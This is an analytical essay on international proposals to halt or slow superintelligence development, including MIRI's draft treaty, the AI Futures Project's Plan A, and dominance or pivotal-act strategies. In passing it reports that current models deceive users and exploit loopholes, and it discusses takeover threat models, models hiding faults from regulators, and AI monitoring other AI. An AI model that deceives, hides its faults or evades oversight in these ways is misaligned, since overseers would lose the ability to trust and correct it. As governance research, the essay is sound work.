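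The draft also restricts research, although Scher and colleagues call this "controversial and normally a bad idea". Without these restrictions, people could use better algorithms to train ever more capable models without exceeding the limits. The restrictions cover research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of training a model across scattered computers, and more efficient AI chips. Governments would interview researchers, keep track of where former AI researchers work, and offer asylum to whistleblowers.

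People could still use existing chatbots and develop AI for particular purposes, such as diagnosing disease or driving cars. The technical body could also authorize larger runs for activities it considered safe.

Penalties would begin with measures such as sanctions. As a last resort, a member could take "protective actions" against a project aimed at superintelligence, including cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes. A country could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

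The agreement has no expiry date, and the halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once alignment researchers have a track record of several years of success, experts agree on methods that would work for superintelligence, and governments have strong controls on misuse. Development might then resume in a single project under global monitoring. Because the Council decides by consensus, either the United States or China could keep the restrictions in place even if everyone else wanted to end them.

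### Would governments agree, and could they catch cheats?

Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not exist. Some politicians have since called for a ban. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes proposed US legislation that would impose a permanent ban and create a federal department to police the industry. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to back Alex Sobel's bill for a ban, but the government rejected the approach. The leaders of several AI companies have asked for less than a ban. AFP's *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for a coordinated slowdown, with support from Elon Musk and Sam Altman.

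Advocates mainly reply that governments would behave differently if they were convinced of the danger. The payoff table partly supports this, since a government that raised its estimate of the risk from 5% to 20% would no longer have a reason to break a working agreement. But both governments would have to change their minds, and their successors would have to stay convinced for as long as the halt lasted. If only the American government believed the higher figure, the Chinese government would still have a reason to cheat.

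It is also unclear what would persuade governments to act in time. A serious accident might, but by then the technology could be much harder to contain. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments not to wait for another warning shot. Scher and colleagues suggest building up to a treaty in stages, starting with hotlines, joint declarations and research on verification.

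Verification works best against large projects. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100s and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be difficult to find. On the draft's assumptions about chip speed, 1,000 H100s could reach the prohibited threshold in about 12 days. That threshold is deliberately low, and a run a hundred times larger would take the same cluster more than three years. A hidden project could therefore break the rules fairly quickly, but it would need far more chips or much better algorithms to reach the frontier.

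Better algorithms are the bigger problem. The computing power needed to reach a given capability has fallen by about a factor of three each year. If that continued, a legal training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match today's 10²⁶ FLOP runs in a little over four years. The smallest cluster that inspectors have to find would shrink at the same rate, from 16 H100s to less than one within three years. If the research restrictions slowed the improvement to a factor of 1.5 a year, the hundredfold gain would take more than eleven years. A ban that lasts for decades therefore depends on the restrictions working very well.

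A secret research group is also harder to find than a data centre. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical to frontier work, so governments could track many of the most important researchers. Tracking them would help more against a large programme than against a few people exploring an unfamiliar approach on ordinary computers.

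The draft's rules for short-notice inspections of suspicious sites are another weakness. The Executive Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own territory. This makes the formal procedure weakest against the two states most capable of cheating, although a refusal would look bad and both countries would still have their spies and satellites.

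Part of the proposal is also out of date. Scher and colleagues judged that running the models of August 2025 wouldn't obviously do much to advance superintelligence, so their draft focuses on preventing new training. They warned that the rules would also have to cover the use of existing models if AI could automate much of AI research. By late 2026, AI systems were doing a growing share of the research at leading companies, so a treaty written now would need to require monitoring of what existing models are doing. This is more intrusive and harder to verify than a restriction on training.

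Past arms control gives some reason to think a ban is possible. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, and the 1991 START treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to retire more than 4,000 nuclear warheads each. States have even banned a weapon in advance, by outlawing lasers designed to blind people. The 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect, which suggests that governments can agree on what they can verify and postpone the rest.

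Arms control can usually survive some failures. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside it, and North Korea left it to build its own. Most people would call that a partial success, but in MIRI's view one such failure with superintelligence could be fatal. The nuclear powers also agreed to limits after they had built large arsenals, whereas a ban would require states to forgo a decisive advantage before anyone has it.

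Convergence Analysis points out another difference. The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki turned world opinion against nuclear weapons, while climate change has been gradual enough for experts to reach a consensus and engineers to develop alternatives. With AI, there might be neither a survivable demonstration of the danger nor much time to respond. The precedents make a treaty between the great powers believable, but they don't show that a treaty could go decades without a single serious failure.

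### Could a ban make things worse?

In a 2023 online debate among people concerned about AI risk, critics argued that a pause would backfire. They thought governments would probably adopt a partial pause that covered some Western countries and left out hardware research. Development would then move to countries with weaker rules, or to illegal laboratories that rented computing power abroad. Safety researchers would have to work with outdated models. When the pause ended, developers could use years of hardware improvements at once, causing a sudden jump in capabilities.

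The objection to a partial pause still applies. Scher and colleagues themselves estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A deal between the two countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. A campaign for a treaty could therefore do harm if it produced only a national ban that didn't persuade other countries to join, which is a reason to make national restrictions conditional on what rivals do.

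The argument that a ban would hold back safety research has weakened. In 2023, critics had in mind a freeze at the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released that year. They believed developers could already align it fairly well and would learn little more from it. A freeze now would leave researchers with plenty to study, because current systems are far more capable and some deceive users and exploit loopholes. The draft agreement also permits exemptions for safety evaluations. The most important problems may appear only in stronger models, however, in which case a long halt would delay their discovery. Advocates of a ban reply that building those models to find the problems may be fatal.

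The critics were also more optimistic about alignment. They argued that researchers can inspect and adjust every number in a neural network, and that training would almost certainly remove a secret plan to harm people because such a plan wouldn't improve the model's performance. Researchers do have that access, but they still can't reliably tell what the numbers mean. The models that lie to users also went through the same kind of training. These problems make it harder to assume that ordinary development will solve alignment, though they don't prove that alignment will fail.

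The worry about stored-up hardware, often called an overhang, depends on the design of the ban. The critics assumed that the computing power available for a given price would keep doubling every 2.5 years, growing 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty, and that developers could put all of it into training as soon as the pause ended. This is a strong objection to a pause that restricts only software, but MIRI's draft would address much of it by banning research on better AI chips and allowing the Council to limit how many chips factories make.

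Some overhang would remain because existing chips would stay in use and factories could keep making more. The world might therefore have a large supply of chips when the agreement ended. That supply could be released slowly if the ending were planned, but not if the agreement collapsed. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chips and the factories, after which a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because they judged the benefits of existing AI to be worth the greater risk.

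The critics also predicted that cheaper hardware would make existing models more powerful by letting them generate many ideas, compare them and check their own work. Developers have since built "reasoning" models that improve their answers by doing more computation while they run. A limit on training wouldn't stop these gains, and each additional monitored data centre could make existing models more useful for prohibited research.

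Even a successful global ban might be harmful if the institutions enforcing it became permanently tyrannical. Under the draft, two governments could monitor researchers, restrict what scientists publish and decide when everyone else may resume work. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is more dangerous, because an aligned superintelligence might leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. That comparison is persuasive to anyone who expects superintelligence soon. If superintelligence is decades away, the world would live with the ban's political risks for much longer before the ban prevented anything.

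### Would enforcement lead to war?

Yudkowsky's 2023 article is best known for proposing airstrikes as a last resort to enforce an international agreement. If a country outside the agreement was building a large computing cluster, Yudkowsky wrote, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and should fear a violation more than a conflict between nations. Without the context of the agreement, this can sound like a demand for immediate bombing. States have used force for similar purposes before, as when the United States and Israel struck Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025.

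Scher and colleagues try to limit the danger. Their draft allows only necessary and proportionate force, forbids annexation and regime change, and requires a public statement of what would end the action. Other members promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues argue that stating the consequences openly should deter violations and make surprises less likely.

The draft's enforcement rules are most believable when a coalition of great powers confronts a weaker state. A strike on China or the United States could start a nuclear war, since a government under attack would probably disregard its promise not to retaliate. The draft lets a member act when it has "credible evidence" that another country is violating the agreement or is about to, but evidence of a secret AI project might be ambiguous. The Council reviews the action only afterwards, and since its decisions require consensus, the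 United States or China could block a finding against itself.

Doing without a treaty also risks war. A state that expected a rival to gain a decisive advantage might still attack, with poorer information and no agreed limits. Some strategists would make the threat of sabotage their main safeguard. Inspections could prevent some conflicts by showing that a suspicious building was harmless. Whether the treaty would make war more likely overall depends on how often inspectors could settle such suspicions before a government felt it had to act.

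## Would a verified slowdown work better than a halt?

A halt has to hold until people know how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. In the AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*, six researchers argue that a deal between the United States and China probably wouldn't last that long. Their proposal, Plan A, is to continue AI development while the deal lasts, at a pace that outsiders can check.

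The same American nonprofit had earlier published *AI 2027*, a forecast in which a race ends in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Plan A instead recommends what the US government should do, predicts how everyone else would react, and narrates the result year by year. The researchers think that describing a policy's success in detail exposes its weak points. In the story, the deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

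They don't expect this to happen. Hamamoto (2026) reports in *What Is AI 2040?* that five of them put the chance at 3–15%. 80,000 Hours interviewed the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, in July for *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, and the summary of that interview gives 5–20%.

### How Plan A would work

The two governments begin by finding the chips. In 2029, companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, and the factories that supply them, declare their large purchases and sales. The threshold then falls to about 2,800. Analysts compare these declarations with satellite images, and each country sends inspectors to the other's facilities. In Hamamoto's account, about 1% of sales can't be traced, mostly because of smuggling. Half of the untraced chips turn up in data centres visible from space, and both governments offer money and amnesty for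 the rest.

All new training stops for about six months while technicians fit data centres with devices that show whether anyone is training a model. Companies can still run their existing models during this time. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that governments could start without the devices by sending people to check that the machines are cold and switched off. That would be expensive, because idle machines can't serve customers. He estimates that a crash programme would need six to 18 months to get a better system working.

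In this scenario, training resumes in 2030 under a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise together. Each government regulates its own companies, without a world regulator. They steer progress towards larger training runs and away from better algorithms, because a government can't recall an idea the way it can switch off a data centre. In 2035, AI matches the best human experts in every field, and the governments stop raising the ceiling. Developers then use these systems to work out how to align stronger ones. The systems are confined to guarded data centres and monitored by rival companies' AIs. Development towards superintelligence resumes in 2040.

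Under this plan, companies would also publish nearly everything about their research, including training methods and live logs of what their research clusters are doing. They would keep private the model weights (the numbers that make up a finished model) and customers' conversations. Kokotajlo favours this mainly because it would expose misbehaviour sooner. An auditor who visits once a month could miss weeks of it, and might mistake dangerous training for harmless safety research. Rival companies reading the logs would have the expertise to recognise dangerous training and a motive to complain about it. Openness would also make it harder to give a model a secret loyalty to its owner. Some of Kokotajlo's co-authors thought ordinary auditing would probably be enough.

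Publication also reduces the reward for inventing a better algorithm, since competitors can copy it. But the first company to use an idea still gains something. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, co-author Romeo Dean has conceded that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress has to come from regulation.

If research is open and progress is limited, dozens of companies in many countries would catch up with the leaders. The authors see this as protection against dictatorship. A six-month lead matters little when progress is slow, but it could be decisive if AI were rapidly improving itself.

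Because the world keeps building chips, the deal also creates a hardware overhang that would speed up any renewed race. The proposed remedy is mutually assured compute destruction, under which the United States and China can each destroy the data centres that the other has built since the deal. One method is to use chips that stop working unless they keep receiving a code from the rival country. Another is to build where the rival can easily reach, with America's new data centres in Mongolia and China's in Canada, so that either country could seize the other's without attacking its homeland. The owner would presumably wreck its chips before losing them. This resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal to deter rivals by threatening sabotage, except that here both sides agree to be vulnerable.

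### What would happen to a cheat?

In one scenario, set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning while people use it. This would be valuable, but it would undermine safety tests carried out before release. The method alarms American regulators but not Chinese ones, and the two presidents argue openly until both countries agree to ban it. If China had refused, the United States could have tried tariffs or other ordinary pressure. Destroying data centres is reserved for violations that a government fears more than losing its own data centres.

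A secret project would take longer to provoke a response, but it would also take longer to succeed. In one example in the scenario, the Chinese government hides smuggled chips beneath a hydroelectric power station. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, puts the hidden share at about 1.5% of computing power in *Introducing Plan A*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He says such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

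A rough calculation gives a similar answer. It uses the paper's estimate that AI improves itself about five times as fast with ten times the computing power. If that relationship also holds for small projects, one with a hundredth of the leaders' computing power would take 25 years to make the progress the leaders could make in one. Published research would shorten this considerably, because projects cheating on the slowdown could copy it.

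Kokotajlo adds that anyone who thinks a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years should expect the largest companies to do it in months if nobody stops them. That is a good reason to prefer a deal to a race, but it doesn't show that Plan A is better than a halt.

### Why not stop completely?

The paper's shutdown variant, Plan S, restricts training and research much as MIRI's draft agreement does. Existing models keep running, and people can use them about twice as much because computing power moves out of training. Progress slows at least tenfold. The paper is sympathetic to Plan S and says it might be better than the paper's own plan.

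They prefer Plan A mainly because they expect any deal to break down. Alexander cites New START, the nuclear treaty that Russia and the United States let expire in 2026 after its suspension in 2023, and the Iran nuclear deal, which barely survived two years. If a shutdown collapsed, the race would restart with little new safety research to draw on, whereas under Plan A researchers would at least have spent several years studying stronger systems and using them to help with alignment.

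A shutdown also gives a hidden project time to overtake everyone else, whereas Plan A lets the open projects move fast enough to stay ahead. Alexander also worries that better chips and algorithms will eventually make it possible to train a dangerous model on a computer small enough for a university to own, and that a long delay leaves people exposed to pandemics or nuclear war that AI might have helped prevent.

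The answer depends mostly on how long a deal would last. A deal with a 5% chance of collapsing each year has a 60% chance of lasting ten years but only a 21% chance of lasting thirty. At 1% a year, those chances rise to 90% and 74%, and a long shutdown looks much more reasonable. Kokotajlo says he might switch to Plan S if he became convinced such deals could hold for decades.

The authors also compared Plan A with less cooperative strategies. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, has a separate set of plans with similar letter names. The table below shows Eli Lifland's outcome estimates, with the range across five authors in the last column, as Hamamoto reports them.

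| Plan | Chance of avoiding AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China and use the extra time for safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through US regulation | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

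Lifland says he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than B, C or D, but not in the exact figures. The comparison has no figures for Plan S, so it can't show whether slowing down is better than stopping.

Kokotajlo thinks Plan A is most likely to fail because regulators approve an AI they wrongly believe to be safe, especially early on, when they have the least experience. The second most likely failure is that the deal collapses, perhaps because of a war over Taiwan unrelated to AI. He acknowledges that people who are very worried about regulators' mistakes should prefer a shutdown. A shutdown mostly requires regulators to notice when somebody is training a large model, while Plan A requires them to decide which new models are safe, possibly when the models are clever enough to hide their faults.

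The project has also run about 100 war games, roughly ten of which began with the two countries already interested in something like Plan A. Those ten went better on average, but in about two of them governments limited computing power without opening up research, made little progress on alignment, and then lost control after a new US administration lifted the limits. In another, alignment succeeded but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping. Because the organisers assumed the hardest diplomatic step, the games are weak evidence about whether a deal is achievable, but they are a useful warning about versions of the plan that leave parts out.

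### An economy that doubles every year

Even with the slowdown, the economy in the scenario would change faster than at any time in history. Output grows by about 50% in 2032, and governments then limit growth to one doubling a year. They need a common limit because unequal growth would upset the balance of power. In Alexander's example, if America grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, the ratio of America's economy to China's would increase about ninefold in a decade.

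In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37, according to 80,000 Hours. Hamamoto, who reread the scenario in October, gives a slower fall, to 17% in 2038. Fees for permits to use chips and robots pay for a citizen's dividend, which rises from $45,000 per American adult in 2032 to about $1 million in 2035. People elsewhere receive an average of $9,000 in 2035, which the scenario describes as a concession to politics.

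James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, called 50% growth in one year close to "science fantasy" and doubted that people would accept the accompanying collapse in employment. The authors say they are unsure of the numbers but confident that AI will transform the economy. Inspectors could count chips even if growth were only 5%. The boom matters more politically, because Alexander hopes it will win over people who would otherwise oppose any slowdown. It also makes the agreement harder to enforce, since governments would have to threaten the data centres that produce most of their wealth.

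### Would governments carry out the threat?

Tom Davidson's main criticism, in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, is that AI could advance much faster if the deal collapsed after several years. He calculates that computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Under Plan A's rule of thumb, each tenfold increase in computing power lets AI improve itself five times faster, so it could improve itself 25 times faster in 2033 and 625 times faster in 2040. A transition to superintelligence that would have taken a year without the deal would take two weeks in 2033, or about 14 hours in 2040. Companies could also immediately start using many algorithms that they knew about but the deal had banned.

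At that speed, a rival would have to detect the violation and destroy the data centres within days or hours. It would also have to be willing to face retaliation for the attack. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that launches its missiles expects retaliation. Here, the same expectation would discourage the rival from punishing the cheat.

China would have a particular reason to hesitate. Each country keeps a reserve of chips, equal to its holdings before the deal, that the other can't destroy. If both lost everything else, China's computing power would fall from about half of America's to a tenth of it. To prevent a quick recovery, the two countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson suggests letting reliable AI systems carry out the attack without human approval, but this would mean relying on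 AI in a world that doesn't yet trust it.

Kokotajlo accepts that governments might back down, but only if they thought the new AI was probably safe. He says even this would be better than the present race. But his argument relies on governments judging the danger correctly, which is where he expects the plan to fail.

Davidson proposes instead to stop building chips and data centres and let algorithms improve slowly. If that went badly, governments could add hardware later, whereas they would struggle to destroy valuable existing hardware. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable plan but worries that new algorithms could break existing safety methods. Spare computing power could also let developers run a safer kind of AI that was ten times less efficient. Both plans create something hard to undo, either data centres that an economy depends on or algorithms that nobody can uninvent.

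Davidson says that a faster restart can't make things much worse if the present course is already 99% likely to end in extinction, but that it could if the risk is 10%. He also fears that Plan A would help China catch up and then win a renewed race, though he thinks the plan reduces the risk of AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of China winning.

### Could the same governments dismantle the chip industry?

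One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why governments with enough political will for Plan A wouldn't go further and destroy many of the existing chips, the factories and the machines needed to equip new factories. In the reader's view, rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years, leaving time to negotiate a new agreement if the first one failed. The reader also thought that governments are much better at controlling physical objects than at judging research. The reader imagined an Indian company publishing a technique that makes its AI seem smoother. Everyone copies it, and overworked regulators learn months later that it may also have made AI more deceptive.

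An author replied that dismantling might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a secret project with 100,000 chips would be more powerful if nobody else had any. The reader answered that chips wear out after about five years, that spies would probably find the project, and that even a clever AI would struggle to take over a world without robots or large data centres. These are good answers if the great powers remain frightened of AI, but weaker if one government loses its fear and keeps a stockpile.

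MIRI's researchers rejected this option for their own draft agreement. The option would be very difficult politically, but Plan A would also do economic damage. The same reader guessed that Plan A's initial pause on training would cause a stock market crash 30% to 50% as large as the one dismantling would cause.

In comments collected in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, MIRI's president, Nate Soares, prefers a shutdown because he doubts that people working with AI would find the right answers about alignment, or that they would listen if the answer was to stop. He still sees some hope in Plan A because it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to a shutdown.

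### Fantasy, surveillance or needless delay?

Other critics think governments would never agree to Plan A. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) points out that the plan has detailed rules for inspection and destruction but no procedure for settling disputes beyond the two presidents bargaining and threatening each other. Few governments would let a rival cripple their economy on those terms. The essay also questions whether China would feel desperate enough to sign, given its strength in robots, batteries and electricity. A co-author of Plan A replied that a better procedure would be welcome, and that whichever country was falling behind would have more reason to want a deal. That reply doesn't explain why the country in front would also sign.

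Plan A can be worth attempting even though the people who proposed it give it low odds. Suppose it has a 10% chance of adoption and would raise the chance of avoiding a takeover from 35% to 72%. Trying for it then raises the overall chance by 3.7 percentage points, provided that a failed attempt does no harm. Failure would have to lower the chance by about four points to cancel that gain. Kokotajlo also thinks that what is politically possible can change quickly, and cites the US government's sudden shift from opposing AI regulation to blocking the release of an Anthropic model.

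The objection about liberty is harder to answer. Séb Krier, a commentator on AI policy, argues that Plan A would give governments tools for repression, such as taps on data centre networks, with too few safeguards against abuse. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* notes that the scenario's guarantee that companies won't store users' requests covers only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, while up to 100 billion can run without it. If people use AI for nearly everything, anyone who can read those requests can monitor most of what they do.

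*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026) replies that the US government can already inspect data centres and take control of companies, and that Plan A would let the public see what officials see. It also denies any wish to nationalize AI companies or create a central planner. In reply to the other essay, an author said the plan would still work with far more private computing. That would help, but a promise of privacy is easy to drop, and no rival government would have a reason to enforce it.

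In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander addresses the narrower fear that inspectors would monitor people's home computers. He argues that they could leave homes alone because training one leading model on ordinary devices would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world. People could still worry about surveillance of the AI services they use.

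Finally, some people think that superintelligence isn't close and that a slowdown would only delay useful inventions. Mowshowitz, who supports studying Plan A without endorsing it, agrees that anyone with that view should oppose the plan. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten replied that AI could still concentrate power or gradually push people aside without a sudden takeover. That is an argument for some regulation, but hardly for anything as burdensome as Plan A.

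### How much of the plan exists?

Axios reports in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that, after a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Catherine Thorbecke reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that AI should always stay under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements. In Plan A, a president proposes a halt to the race and China agrees to inspections within a year. The current talks may be a beginning, but neither side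 has offered to limit anything.

On 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Disclosure and independent checks would support Plan A's system of open research, but the proposal doesn't include a ceiling on capability or an inventory of chips.

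The closest proposal to a ceiling came from OpenAI on the same day. According to The Next Web's article *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman asked AI developers to agree on a series of limits and to pass each one only after showing adequate safeguards. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next word in a text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words.

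Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to collaborate. He argued that perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. He also argued that relying on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. Such training can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. The governments in Plan A would face the same measurement problem, because they can't raise a limit on capabilities together unless they agree on where that limit is.

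Companies that coordinate without governments also face a legal risk. According to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work needn't wait for one. In a November survey by the US Chamber of Commerce, most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. A ceiling set by law would avoid much of the problem, because companies would be obeying a regulator.

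| Part of Plan A | Nearest equivalent in December 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| US–China agreement | A dialogue and an incident channel | Any limit on AI development |
| Inventory of chips | US export controls, weakened by smuggling | Public declarations and mutual inspections |
| Verification devices | Early development work | Equipment ready for large-scale use |
| Shared capability ceiling | OpenAI's proposal | An agreed measure and government enforcement |
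| Open research | Companies' own reports on their models | Published training methods and live logs |
| Many companies near the frontier | A few American leaders, with Chinese rivals months behind | Dozens of companies in many countries |
| Compute destruction | Nothing | Remote shut-off codes and data centres abroad |

Chip smuggling could spoil a deal that both governments wanted. If China doesn't know where all its chips are, it can't prove that it isn't hiding any. Kokotajlo therefore favors either enforcing the export controls properly or repealing them.

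Kokotajlo has also changed his mind about the order, and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to match it. In August, the authors suggested several ways to begin, such as requiring companies to devote 70% of their computing power to serving customers, or letting them automate AI research only with models at least nine months old. Kokotajlo argues that this would slow China as well, because Chinese developers copy so much American work. If he is right, the United States would lose less of its lead by acting first than critics of a one-sided pause expect.

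## Is it safer for a trusted company or country to get there first?

A slowdown works only if rivals agree to it. People who doubt that rivals will agree often prefer to make sure that somebody careful reaches superintelligence first. They believe somebody will build it anyway, because it could bring so much money and power, and that the possible builders differ in how careful they are and in what they would do with it. They also think a builder with a comfortable lead could use some of that time to work on safety, or use the finished system to stop everyone else.

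Suppose, for illustration, that a careful developer would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it finished first, and a careless one 50%. If each is equally likely to finish first, the overall risk is 35%. Helping the careful developer until it has an 80% chance of winning cuts the risk to 26%. But the help may also speed up the race and leave both developers less time for safety. If that adds nine percentage points to each developer's risk, the overall risk returns to 35%.

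*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, calls the most ambitious form of this view the "dominance doctrine". Its supporters expect the first superintelligence to let its owner easily neutralize every rival's defences. Two of the four researchers work for ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, but the paper describes the disagreement fairly. It observes that people who expect dominance and people who expect extinction mostly agree about how fast AI will improve and how powerful it will become, but disagree about whether its builders could keep control. People who are sure that nobody could control a superintelligence have no reason to care who builds it first.

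### A careful company at the frontier

The least ambitious version needs only a company that takes the danger seriously and keeps up with its competitors. Such a company can study the strongest models, test safety methods on them and speak with some authority when governments write rules. The usual example is Anthropic. If it stopped, only less careful companies would be developing the most advanced models.

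*A frontier AI company should shut down* argues that a company would do more good by closing than by staying open. The essay accepts that a closed company can't do safety research, but argues that companies' safety research does little to reduce the risk of an AI takeover. It also says that a shutdown probably wouldn't bring regulation or cooperation by itself. Its argument about speed is more persuasive. AI companies admit that competition stops them from slowing down, and the essay asks why that would change later.

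This is a serious problem for a company with no authority over its rivals. If it is three months ahead and pauses for four, it loses the lead to a rival it trusts less. It can pause for longer only if the others pause too, so an agreement with them matters more than its lead.

### A national project

Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, puts more hope in a state. In *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the US government would be running some form of AI project, which he calls "The Project", by 2027 or 2028. This is mainly a forecast, though he also thinks it is the only sane option. He imagines the leading companies merging more or less voluntarily and working with the Pentagon much as Boeing does, while a few hundred core researchers move to a secure site. He suggests that the Senate should confirm the officials in charge, because Congress knew nothing of the Manhattan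 Project.

He thinks start-ups can't do the job. A private company probably couldn't stop Chinese spies from stealing its model weights if those became their main target, and the theft would wipe out the lead. A chief executive with sole command of a superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. For hundreds of years, courts, armies and constitutions have restrained the people who control weapons, but he says the special governance structures of AI labs failed the first time they were tested. He was apparently thinking of OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and took him back within days.

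His safety argument depends on the size of the lead. With a lead of only two months, the United States would have to rush through the most dangerous stage, when AI systems are rapidly building better ones. With two years, it could stop for six months to investigate a worrying result, or move much of its computing power to alignment research.

Once an American victory looked certain, the United States would offer China and other countries a deal. They would accept limits on dangerous uses of AI and give up their own superintelligence projects. In return they would share the peaceful benefits and receive a promise of non-interference. Aschenbrenner models this deal on the nuclear order, in which countries that renounced the bomb got help with civilian nuclear power.

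He thinks an earlier treaty would be unstable. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. A country could gain far more by cheating on an AI treaty, because a lead of a few months might be decisive.

Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds that Aschenbrenner's forecasts have been more accurate on computing power and energy than on politics. Commercial deals and looser export controls don't fit the security crackdown that Aschenbrenner expected. His forecast of The Project could still come true by 2028, but a plan that relies on a competent government depends on getting the politics right. Aschenbrenner complained that hardly anyone had worked out how to organize such a project. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, has since proposed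 four priorities and seven safety features for one.

### The AI Leviathan

A company or country that wins the race still has to stop anyone from starting another. The AI Leviathan, an idea associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the economist Samuel Hammond, would do this permanently. Convergence Analysis defines it as a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with AI, that can enforce existential security. It resembles what Bostrom calls a singleton, a permanent world government with only one decision-making agency.

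The first developer might establish the Leviathan by force, imposing a halt on everyone else, or states might set it up together by consent. Pimpale notes in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that a treaty creating a joint AI project, with severe penalties for countries that broke it, would give the project's leaders a decisive advantage without any open violence. This would be much like the coalition in MIRI's draft agreement, except that MIRI's coalition would enforce a halt without a superintelligence of its own.

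The Leviathan version has a clearer end state than the other two, in which a careful company or a national project might win and have no idea what to do next. But its strategy is vaguer, because its supporters don't know who should build the Leviathan.

### One act that ends the race

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, argues that a leader who wants to stop everyone else from building powerful AI would have to use its own to take one very large action, which he calls a "pivotal act". He expects that within two years of the first developer becoming able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, because chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving. A weak, safe system couldn't stop any of them.

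Yudkowsky's usual example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He says he doesn't advocate this and chose it as a slight overestimate of the power required. He uses it mainly to show how hard alignment is. A system that could design tiny machines to hunt down every GPU could also kill everyone, and its makers would have to get its goals right on the first serious attempt. He would accept a system with less than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people, and he thinks developers are not on course to achieve even that. The only alternative he mentions is a complete worldwide halt to progress in hardware and software, which is close to what he called for the following year.

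Critch (2022), in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, agrees that an unsafe project would probably cause extinction if the world let it continue. But he thinks the first developer should not plan to shut down the others by force, and that such a plan would do harm long before anyone carried it out. A company that intends to hack, sabotage or threaten its competitors has to hire people who will tolerate this, and some of them will later leave for other companies. Competitors who find out will fear for their property and physical safety, so they will race harder and take more risks. Inside the company, people will distrust colleagues who seem unconvinced. If they build a powerful system, they will feel pressure to use it before anyone can stop them.

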